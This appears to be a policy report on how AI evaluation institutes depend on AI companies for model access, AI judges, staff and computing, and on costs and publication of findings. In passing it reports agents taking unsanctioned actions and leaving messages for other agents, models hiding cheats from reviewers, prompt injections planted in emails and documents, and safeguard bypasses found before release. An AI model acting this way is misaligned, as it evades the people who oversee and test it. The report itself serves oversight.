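An institute can depend on an AI company in four ways. It needs the company's cooperation to test its model. It may use another of the company's models as a judge, reviewer, auditor or research assistant. It may borrow the company's tools, staff and computing. And it needs all of this to continue on acceptable terms, even if the company or its government changes its position. These kinds of reliance need different remedies, since a law that gives an institute access to the model under test would not replace an AI judge that a supplier has withdrawn.

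### Access by permission

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, found that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). It recommended a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when someone identified a harm. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI policy.

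Without such powers, a company can skip the institute, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It can also release a model after the institute has found problems with it. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of a House of Lords debate in June, a member alleged that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, including some that might extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on the risks, but did not address the allegation.

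Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Both accounts could be true, because a narrow bypass can still produce one dangerous answer. But Anthropic alone decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

Voluntary access can be patchy even in a company's home country. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still lacked Mythos weeks after its release.

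### Nineteen days without two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive. It required the company to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

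The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work because every other model the company tried, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

The claim that President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act comes from a question in the Lords on 16 June. The minister neither confirmed nor corrected it. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately and doesn't mention a 90-minute deadline. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says in its analysis *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the letter came from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

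Foreign governments that used either model as customers lost access, as did American users. It is less clear whether AISI lost access. Anthropic announced no exception for evaluators. The minister told the Lords that AISI had tested both models before release, but did not say whether it could still use them. AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when its agents began their unsanctioned actions.

American organisations regained access first. The US government approved Mythos 5 for a selected set of them on 26 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The day before, it was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its remaining American and foreign partners. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

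The direct damage to evaluation work was probably small. Both models had been available for only three days, so few teams could have built anything that depended on them, and all other Claude models stayed available. An institute that used Opus 4.8 to read transcripts would have noticed no difference. An order covering every Claude model would have been far more disruptive, because AISI would also have lost the programming agent its staff used.

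That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the US government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Two leading suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had therefore limited access to their newest models within about two weeks because of the same government. In July, a House of Commons committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

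### The Pentagon dispute and civilian evaluators

A state can also cut itself off from a supplier. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, MeriTalk reports, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

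The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) set out in a court brief. The company challenged them in separate courts, which reached opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, federal court in California | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | The judge temporarily blocked it | – |
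| 8 April | – | The court refused to pause it |
| Late August | The judge ruled for Anthropic | – |
| 25 September | – | The court upheld it by two votes to one |

The California court found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon then told the appeals court that this ruling didn't help Anthropic there because the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

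SupplyChainBrain's *Appeals Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Shed 'Supply Chain Risk' Label* (2026) reports that the surviving designation bars Anthropic from Department of Defense contracts, but CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce. The president's broader order would have covered CAISI, but the California judge had blocked it by the time of the April ruling, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) confirms.

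CAISI also kept testing Claude. In July it published scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with system-level safeguards switched off, so it must still have had special access. The dispute therefore doesn't seem to have stopped civilian evaluators from testing Anthropic's models, except perhaps for a few weeks before the March injunction. It is harder to tell whether the dispute discouraged them from using Claude as a judge or assistant, because CAISI rarely names the models it uses for this work.

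The dispute may instead have affected CAISI through its staffing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI's leader in April after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every company has that ability with a model it runs on its own servers. If this is a risk for a military user, it is also a risk for an institute that uses such a model to determine whether the company's product or a rival's has passed a test.

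### Terms that come with a hosted judge

Even when service continues, the supplier can change the service an institute receives. Anthropic's June fix for Fable 5 was a new safety classifier, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a request is flagged, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice.

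For most customers this is a minor nuisance. But suppose an institute asks Fable 5 to review 1,000 transcripts of hacking tests, and the classifier blocks 100 of them. Opus 4.8 would then review those 100, which would probably be the ones that look most dangerous. The two models may have different error rates, so the institute would need to record which model gave each verdict and validate both models.

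Anthropic also requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. If an institute used Fable 5 on standard terms to review a private test, Anthropic would hold the questions and perhaps a competitor's answers. A government could try to negotiate an exemption, but a small team might not think to ask for one until it had sent the data.

### What cooperation buys

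Companies and institutes have good reason to work closely together, because an outside tester with only a public account learns much less. According to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. Cooperation with Anthropic also let CAISI test Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June, so the government had its own evaluators' assessment of the fix before the controls ended.

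Companies may sometimes give deeper access voluntarily than under a legal demand. According to RUSI, they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI, which cannot fine anyone, has collaborated voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI and announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Companies have even let it attack their internal monitors.

After the June episode, Anthropic offered the US government much more help. It promised earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, a "significant" amount of computing power, and evaluations and tools the government could use across the industry. This could help a team of CAISI's size a lot. Five engineers on loan for a year, for example, would be worth $1.75 million at IFP's rate, or more than a sixth of CAISI's $10 million budget.

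Critics worry that such help gives the company leverage. An institute that has planned its year around borrowed engineers and computing has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, even if nobody threatens it. The lent staff may also learn how the government tests models, including their employer's. If the company offers tools for use across the industry, it would also be helping to design tests for its competitors.

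The way the results reach the public can also favour the company. In its June announcement, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed Anthropic's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be right, but Anthropic was relaying the evaluator's verdict in support of its own product. Khanna's letter cites reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements and had been blocked from publishing assessments. If those reports are accurate, outsiders can't easily check what the agreements let a company control, and part of the pressure on CAISI comes from its own government.

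RUSI describes a risk of capture in the other direction. Companies negotiate access individually, without a common standard, and can win valuable contracts by being trusted partners of the US government. A company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk also has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. Institutes and companies may therefore each have reasons to please the other, which makes it harder for tests to be independent.

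There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access. It has published unflattering results about its closest partners, including a September finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But a company that disliked such results could submit fewer models, and AISI could do nothing about it. An institute could reduce this conflict of interest with little effort by publishing the terms of its agreements, insisting on its right to publish results, and keeping company staff away from the private tests and the final scoring.

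### A model no supplier can withdraw

Open-weight models are the main fallback for the AI judges, reviewers and assistants. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists their advantages. An institute can run one privately, without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to a particular task. The developer can't change or withdraw a copy the institute has already downloaded.

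This stability can save staff time, because a team can validate a scanner once and keep using it on similar transcripts until it decides to replace the model.

The disadvantage is that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones. AISI compared open models with earlier closed ones, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

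CAISI and AISI have assessed the three leading Chinese open models in 2026:

| Model | Comparable closed model, all subjects | Cyber skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | GPT-5, about 8 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older, on AISI's narrow tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | Level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Not assessed | Above GLM-5.2 but well below the best US models |

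UK AISI and CAISI report the Kimi K3 result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, a few months after closed models first did so. The best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten.

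Developers' own figures can make their models' lag behind competitors look smaller. According to DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI used a different set of benchmarks, some of them private, and found a lag of about eight months.

CAISI calculates overall ability with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model completes the task is

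p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that GPT-5.5 completes 90% of the time, the formula gives DeepSeek a success rate of about 39%.

The gap also depends heavily on the subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. An institute might lose little by using GLM-5.2 to mark science answers but a great deal by using it to build test software.

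A model's lag is also smallest at release. GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on cyber tasks when it came out in June. A team still using it in December has a tool roughly as capable as a ten-month-old closed model. A team that freezes its judge to avoid revalidating it falls further behind each month.

### Is a reviewer that far behind good enough?

None of these assessments measured how well a model marks answers or reads transcripts. Such reviewing is often easier than doing the task, especially when the reviewer has the original score and an official solution, as CAISI's reviewers did.

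AISI used GPT-4.1 to scan transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first auditor, and Opus 4.1 was the best judge in Anthropic's validation of Bloom. All three models are older than Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched on narrow cyber tasks. If that ability carries over to reviewing, an institute could use an open model to repeat much of the AI-assisted work that these teams did in 2025. The model should easily be able to recognise a refusal or check whether an email contained a password.

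However, newer agents write longer transcripts and reveal less of their reasoning, and an agent that is better at hacking than its reviewer may hide a cheat in code the reviewer doesn't understand. AISI also warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model several months behind is therefore a doubtful choice as the only reviewer of the newest agents' most dangerous tests.

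An open model could still be valuable as a second reviewer. Suppose a closed model catches 90% of cheats and an open one catches 80%, and the team checks any transcript that either model flags. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of the cheats. If the open model misses everything the closed one does, the pair catches no more than the closed model alone, but the team still has a backup if the closed model becomes unavailable. Using both models also means people have to check more false alarms.

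A model that reviews transcripts also has to resist manipulation, because a transcript can contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. AISI's July agents left messages for other agents, so one could conceivably leave a message for the reviewer. CAISI tested a similar weakness by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed US models.

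The Chinese origin of these models raises a different concern. Lionel Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on them "for obvious reasons", and proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, which he advises, lead the training of a British model for millions of pounds. A downloaded model can't be switched off from Beijing, but it could still contain biases that its developer trained into it, which matters most for politically sensitive judgements. Khanna cites reports that CAISI has stopped publishing findings on content manipulation by Chinese models, so other institutes now have less information about that risk. A cheap British model would avoid the concern about Chinese origin, but it would probably be a worse reviewer than the Chinese models.

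An institute can test the fallback before needing it. It could run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 on transcripts that people have already marked and compare the model's errors with those of its usual reviewer. It could reuse the human marks, so testing another candidate would take little extra staff time.

### Whose computers run the fallback

An evaluation team that runs a downloaded model on rented computers still depends on the company that owns them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based servers, which kept its data away from the Chinese developers but left it dependent on a cloud provider. Some cloud providers, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also develop AI models.

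This is a bigger problem for Britain because foreign providers own and operate most of the computing capacity in its data centres. Amro Awad of the University of Oxford warned that if those companies or their governments restricted access, servers on British soil "could become unusable".

A public supercomputer such as Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, removes that particular risk. AISI's engineering playbook already covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. But public machines have many other users, and an AI judge has to be available when the evaluation runs, so an institute that plans to fall back on Isambard-AI should reserve time in advance.

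A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored in the compact format that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Storing it would require at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, and processing transcripts would take additional memory. To review thousands of transcripts quickly, the institute would need several such sets of chips.

Running the model properly also takes skill. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to make sure that it had configured GLM-5.2 correctly. The model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a custom prompt from Z.ai. The supplier does much of this work when it hosts the model. An institute that hosts its own model gains independence but has fewer engineers left for evaluations.

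### Suppliers, contracts and laws

Open models can replace a judge or an assistant, but they can't give an institute access to a closed model it wants to test. The available remedies cover different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Protects access to the model under test | Protects the judges and assistants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | No | Yes, if only one fails | One government can restrict all the leading US suppliers |
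| Contract with a company | Partly | Partly | An export order overrides it |
| Agreement between governments | Partly | Partly | Either government can abandon it |
| Legal power of access | Yes | No | Hard to enforce against a foreign company |
| Open-weight model on a public computer | Only if the model under test is open | Yes | Less capable, and costly to run |

The simplest precaution is to have a second supplier. Inspect makes it easy to switch, and an institute needs judges from more than one company anyway to check for bias. But a second supplier helps less if one event can interrupt both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each supplier has a 10% chance of a serious interruption in a given year. If the interruptions are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that Washington restricts both suppliers at once, the total rises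 to about 6%. After June 2026, nobody should treat that shared risk as zero. An open model is a better backup against such a restriction because the institute doesn't need a supplier's continued permission to use it.

Contracts are more useful against ordinary commercial changes. An institute could ask for six months' notice before the company withdraws a model, a version that the company won't alter, no automatic switching to another model, and no retention of the institute's data. None of these terms would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the directive whatever it had promised its customers. The University of Surrey therefore recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

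Legal powers would solve the problem of companies declining to submit models. The EU already has them. In June, the British minister was still defending a system in which existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors. In October, after a change of government, ministers tabled a clause that would give them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

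The value of a power to test depends on the access it specifies. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but, as RUSI notes, doesn't define it, so a reluctant company could supply only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on. The British law would need to state that evaluators can demand a version with reduced safeguards, enough time to test it and, ideally, the model's full written reasoning.

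Even a well-written British law could conflict with an American one. If Britain demanded a model for testing while the United States forbade its export, Anthropic would have to break one country's law, and it would almost certainly obey the United States, where it has its headquarters. Only the two governments could resolve that conflict. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement that included sharing access to models, but the directive of June 2026 still applied to every foreign national, with no exception for allied evaluators in Anthropic's account of it.

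## What oversight still costs in staff and computing

Legal powers and backup models are useful only if an institute has staff to use them and computers to run the models. The Institute for Progress has estimated what CAISI would need, and the European Commission has started hiring for its new enforcement duties.

### What a fully equipped CAISI would cost

In 2026, IFP estimated the cost of the work that the US government's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but it would leave out many secondary tasks. An "equipped" centre that could do everything in the plan would cost $84 million. NIST's request of $27 million for 2027 would roughly cover the limited version.

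Most of the money would go on staff. IFP estimates about $350,000 per post by taking a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplying it by 1.8 to cover other employment costs. Using one figure for every post overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The table shows how many posts each part of the equipped centre's budget would pay for if spent entirely on staff.

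| Work | Cost per year | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Building tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and standards bodies | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing account for the rest. At IFP's rates for these, the total is between $74 million and $79 million, a little below the headline figure.

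IFP's estimate makes no explicit allowance for AI assistance, but it may include some indirectly, because IFP compared its numbers with staffing at institutions such as AISI, whose staff already use AI tools. If better tools doubled the output of everyone who builds or runs tests, the same work would take 55 people instead of 109, saving about $19 million in staff costs and $4 million in related overheads and contracts. The equipped centre would still cost about $61 million, more than twice NIST's request.

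Another assumption that probably makes the estimate too low is that engineers will move from building tests to running them once the first set is complete. If models outgrow tests as quickly as they outgrew AISI's biology questions, many of the 70 engineers IFP assigns to building tests will have to continue. Research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack could also use many more staff, but IFP kept its staffing figures conservative because organisations outside government can do much of this work. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

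CAISI can also have other organisations build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems, developed it with CAISI and ran it on about 30 frontier models. The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy said the government must also analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Outsourcing therefore removes much of the building work, but CAISI must still make the choices that AI research assistants handle badly. Outsourcing can also be slow. The two organisations announced their partnership in February 2025 and published this first benchmark 20 months later.

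### The EU's new duties

The EU's AI Office has to do more than test models, because it also enforces a law. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. Judging by how AISI and CAISI use their tools, software could shorten the first two tasks in this table much more than the last two:

| Power | Work for the office | What software could shorten |
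|---|---|---|
| Request information | Draft questions, read companies' technical documents and find gaps | Much of the reading and comparison |
| Evaluate a model | Obtain access, including to source code, then run tests or appoint outside experts | Running tests, scoring answers and a first reading of transcripts |
| Investigate and require measures | Establish a breach or serious risk, negotiate, and order a remedy or even a recall | Searching the evidence, but little of the negotiation |
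| Impose a fine | Justify a penalty of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Some drafting, but very little of the judgement |

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers at AI companies, and businesses that build on their models. An AI model could sort these messages and summarise long technical replies. But the replies may contain trade secrets, so the office shouldn't paste one company's documents into a model that runs on a competitor's servers. An open-weight model on the office's own computers would avoid this problem.

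The checking cost, r, is also likely to be higher for a regulator. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company facing a fine that large would very probably challenge it in court, where its lawyers would look for mistakes in every transcript the office relied on. AISI's findings carry no legal penalty, so it can publish results that are less certain.

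### Hiring in Brussels

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Including the unit for regulation and compliance brings the total to 71 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). The Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027. A panel of 60 independent experts can also help, but it doesn't replace permanent staff.

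Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission will have 111 people at the end of 2027, 49 short of that target, if both units count towards it and the Commission fills all 40 posts without losing anyone.

Those 111 people would need a multiplier of about 1.4 to do the work of 160. If software made half their work ten times faster and checking took a tenth of the original effort, the multiplier would be about 1.5. If preparing evidence for court raised checking to a quarter of the original effort, the multiplier would fall to 1.25, equivalent to about 139 people. Tools could therefore close much of the gap, but the office can't count on them to close all of it.

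The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities. AISI pays more than the usual civil service rates and accepts almost any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

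AI tools don't solve this problem, because the people who can tell whether a tool's output is right are the hardest to recruit. More automated testing may even increase demand for them. The Commission has since filled some gaps, including the post of chief scientific adviser, but it still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October 2026, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

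### Longer tasks and larger token bills

Automated tests also need computing, and the amount grows as models improve. In the joint international exercise of 2025, raising the limit above 2.5 million tokens per attempt barely helped two open models. Newer models can benefit from far higher limits.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI ran in parallel with Irregular, a security company. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

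The limit also affects how fast models appear to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. It estimates that the best models can complete tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours when limited to 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A government that kept the old limit would therefore underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving. No model AISI tested completed the 20-hour network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

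More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five public tests:

| Test | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
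| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their usual limits are already high. On HealthBench, however, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. An institute can save money by finding where extra tokens stop helping, but it has to run some expensive tests first. It may also have to repeat them, because newer models often benefit from extra tokens up to a higher limit.

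### Is 8% enough for computing?

IFP sets aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing. That would give the equipped centre about $5.7 million a year and the limited one about $1.8 million.

The equipped centre's allowance is plenty for the narrow cyber tests AISI ran in early 2026. At a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 per model, roughly what CAISI would pay for one week of a technical employee's time. The allowance would cover 800 such rounds.

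Computing costs rise quickly with longer tasks. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and can use billions on week-long work. If $60 buys 50 million tokens, a run of one billion costs $1,200. Ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $240,000 per model. Testing ten models a year would cost $2.4 million, more than the limited centre's entire computing allowance.

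AISI's figures also give a rough estimate of how fast costs could grow. With a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of cyber task that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. The number of tokens an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If evaluators keep choosing tasks at the limit of models' ability, each attempt will need between 3.5 and 6 times as many tokens after a year. The price per token would have to fall by roughly 70–80% a year to keep costs steady. Prices are falling, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, so the real increase in cost should be smaller.

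A fixed percentage of staff costs is a poor way to budget for computing. In the example where tools halved the number of people who build and run tests, the 8% allowance would drop from $5.7 million to $4.0 million. But the centre would run just as many tests and would also have to pay for the AI models that do part of the staff's work. An institute should base its computing budget on the number of models it expects to test and the length of the tasks. Otherwise, it will find it harder to refuse free computing from a company whose models it is testing, like the computing Anthropic offered the US government.

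### Stopping a test early

An institute can save computing by ending a test once more runs would hardly change the result. If a model passes a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of its pass rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 runs, the standard error of the measured pass rate is 0.05 if the model passes half of them, but only about 0.02 if it passes 95%. A team that accepts a standard error of 0.05 therefore needs 100 runs at the 50% pass rate and 19 at the 95% rate. If it plans 100 runs for every task, most of the runs on tasks where the model nearly always succeeds are unnecessary.

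optstop, a free add-on to Inspect, makes this decision during the test. As Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains, it calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score given the results so far. By default it uses a 97% interval, and in the published tests it stopped when the interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. It applies this rule both to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks. It can also stop when the interval has almost ceased to narrow. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

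Very low scores need more care, because one success may be the most important result. A model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The simple formula would then give a standard error of zero, as if the team could be certain that the model never succeeds. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop, so the test runs longer.

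Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Shortening the tests changed the average score by a mean of 0.6 percentage points and at most 2.2. Savings were generally smallest for mid-range scores, as the formula suggests, and largest for tests scored on a continuous scale.

These savings may not carry over to tests of agents. The nine settings used questions, mathematics problems and writing tasks, with up to 2,000 runs in each. A set of 71 hacking challenges with five attempts at each has only 355 runs. By the simple formula, a model that passes half of them would need about 1,900 runs to reach a 97% interval 5 points wide, so optstop could end that test early only under its second rule or with a looser target. Pilditch acknowledges that smaller tests leave less to save. In a separate simulation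 of pass-or-fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so an institute should treat a narrow interval as somewhat less certain than it looks.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends starting with completed tests, to check that stopping early would have given the same scores. A team can then run optstop in "shadow mode", where it records when it would have stopped but lets the test continue. This precaution is sensible and takes little staff time. The team also has to shuffle the tasks, which Inspect doesn't do by default, because an early estimate would be biased if the easy tasks came first.

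Stopping early can also save reading time, since there are fewer transcripts. But enough runs for a precise score may be too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 0.3% of runs, a full test of 2,000 runs should contain about six cases, while one that stops after 400 should contain about one. A team that also wants to find cheating or unsanctioned actions should decide how many runs it needs for that before it lets optstop end the test.

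Even a large saving may not last long. If optstop cut the cost of agent tests by 57%, and the cost of each attempt then grew by a factor of 3.5 to 6 each year, the bill would return to its old level in six to eight months.

### Findings the public doesn't see

More staff and cheaper tests don't help the public if a government doesn't share the results. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* said the pause would last while the government implemented a new executive order.

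President Trump had signed the order a week earlier. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd objected to the reported halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing findings helps the whole research community and warns American businesses about unsafe Chinese models, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

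The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold a model's method, but not necessarily its score. AISI has published scores for attacks on simulated networks without publishing all the tasks.

The halt was partial. The joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills that AISI published in July included CAISI's work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre had issued draft guidance in November on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, with comments open until 22 February. The guidance covers how other evaluators can test, but does not include CAISI's findings. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

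Officials can still use CAISI's unpublished findings, but foreign institutes can't build on them and outside researchers can't find the errors in them. NIST hopes the extra money it has requested will double the number of reports. If CAISI's reports remain secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the amount of sound work doubles too.
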